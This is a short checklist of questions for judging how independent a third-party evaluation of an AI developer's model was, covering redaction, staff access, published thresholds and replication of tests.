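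- Did the evaluator use the developer's own model to analyse the evidence, and did anyone check the results another way?
- Could the developer approve, delay or redact the report? If so, does the report say how many passages are missing and why?
- Could staff speak to the evaluator without their employer finding out what they had said?
- Did the evaluator have the right to withdraw and say so publicly? Could the developer withdraw without anyone knowing?
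- Which threshold did the evaluator compare the results with, and had the developer published it beforehand?
- Has anyone else repeated the main tests?
- What did the evaluator try to find out and fail to? If the report doesn't mention a danger, check whether anyone had permission to look for it.
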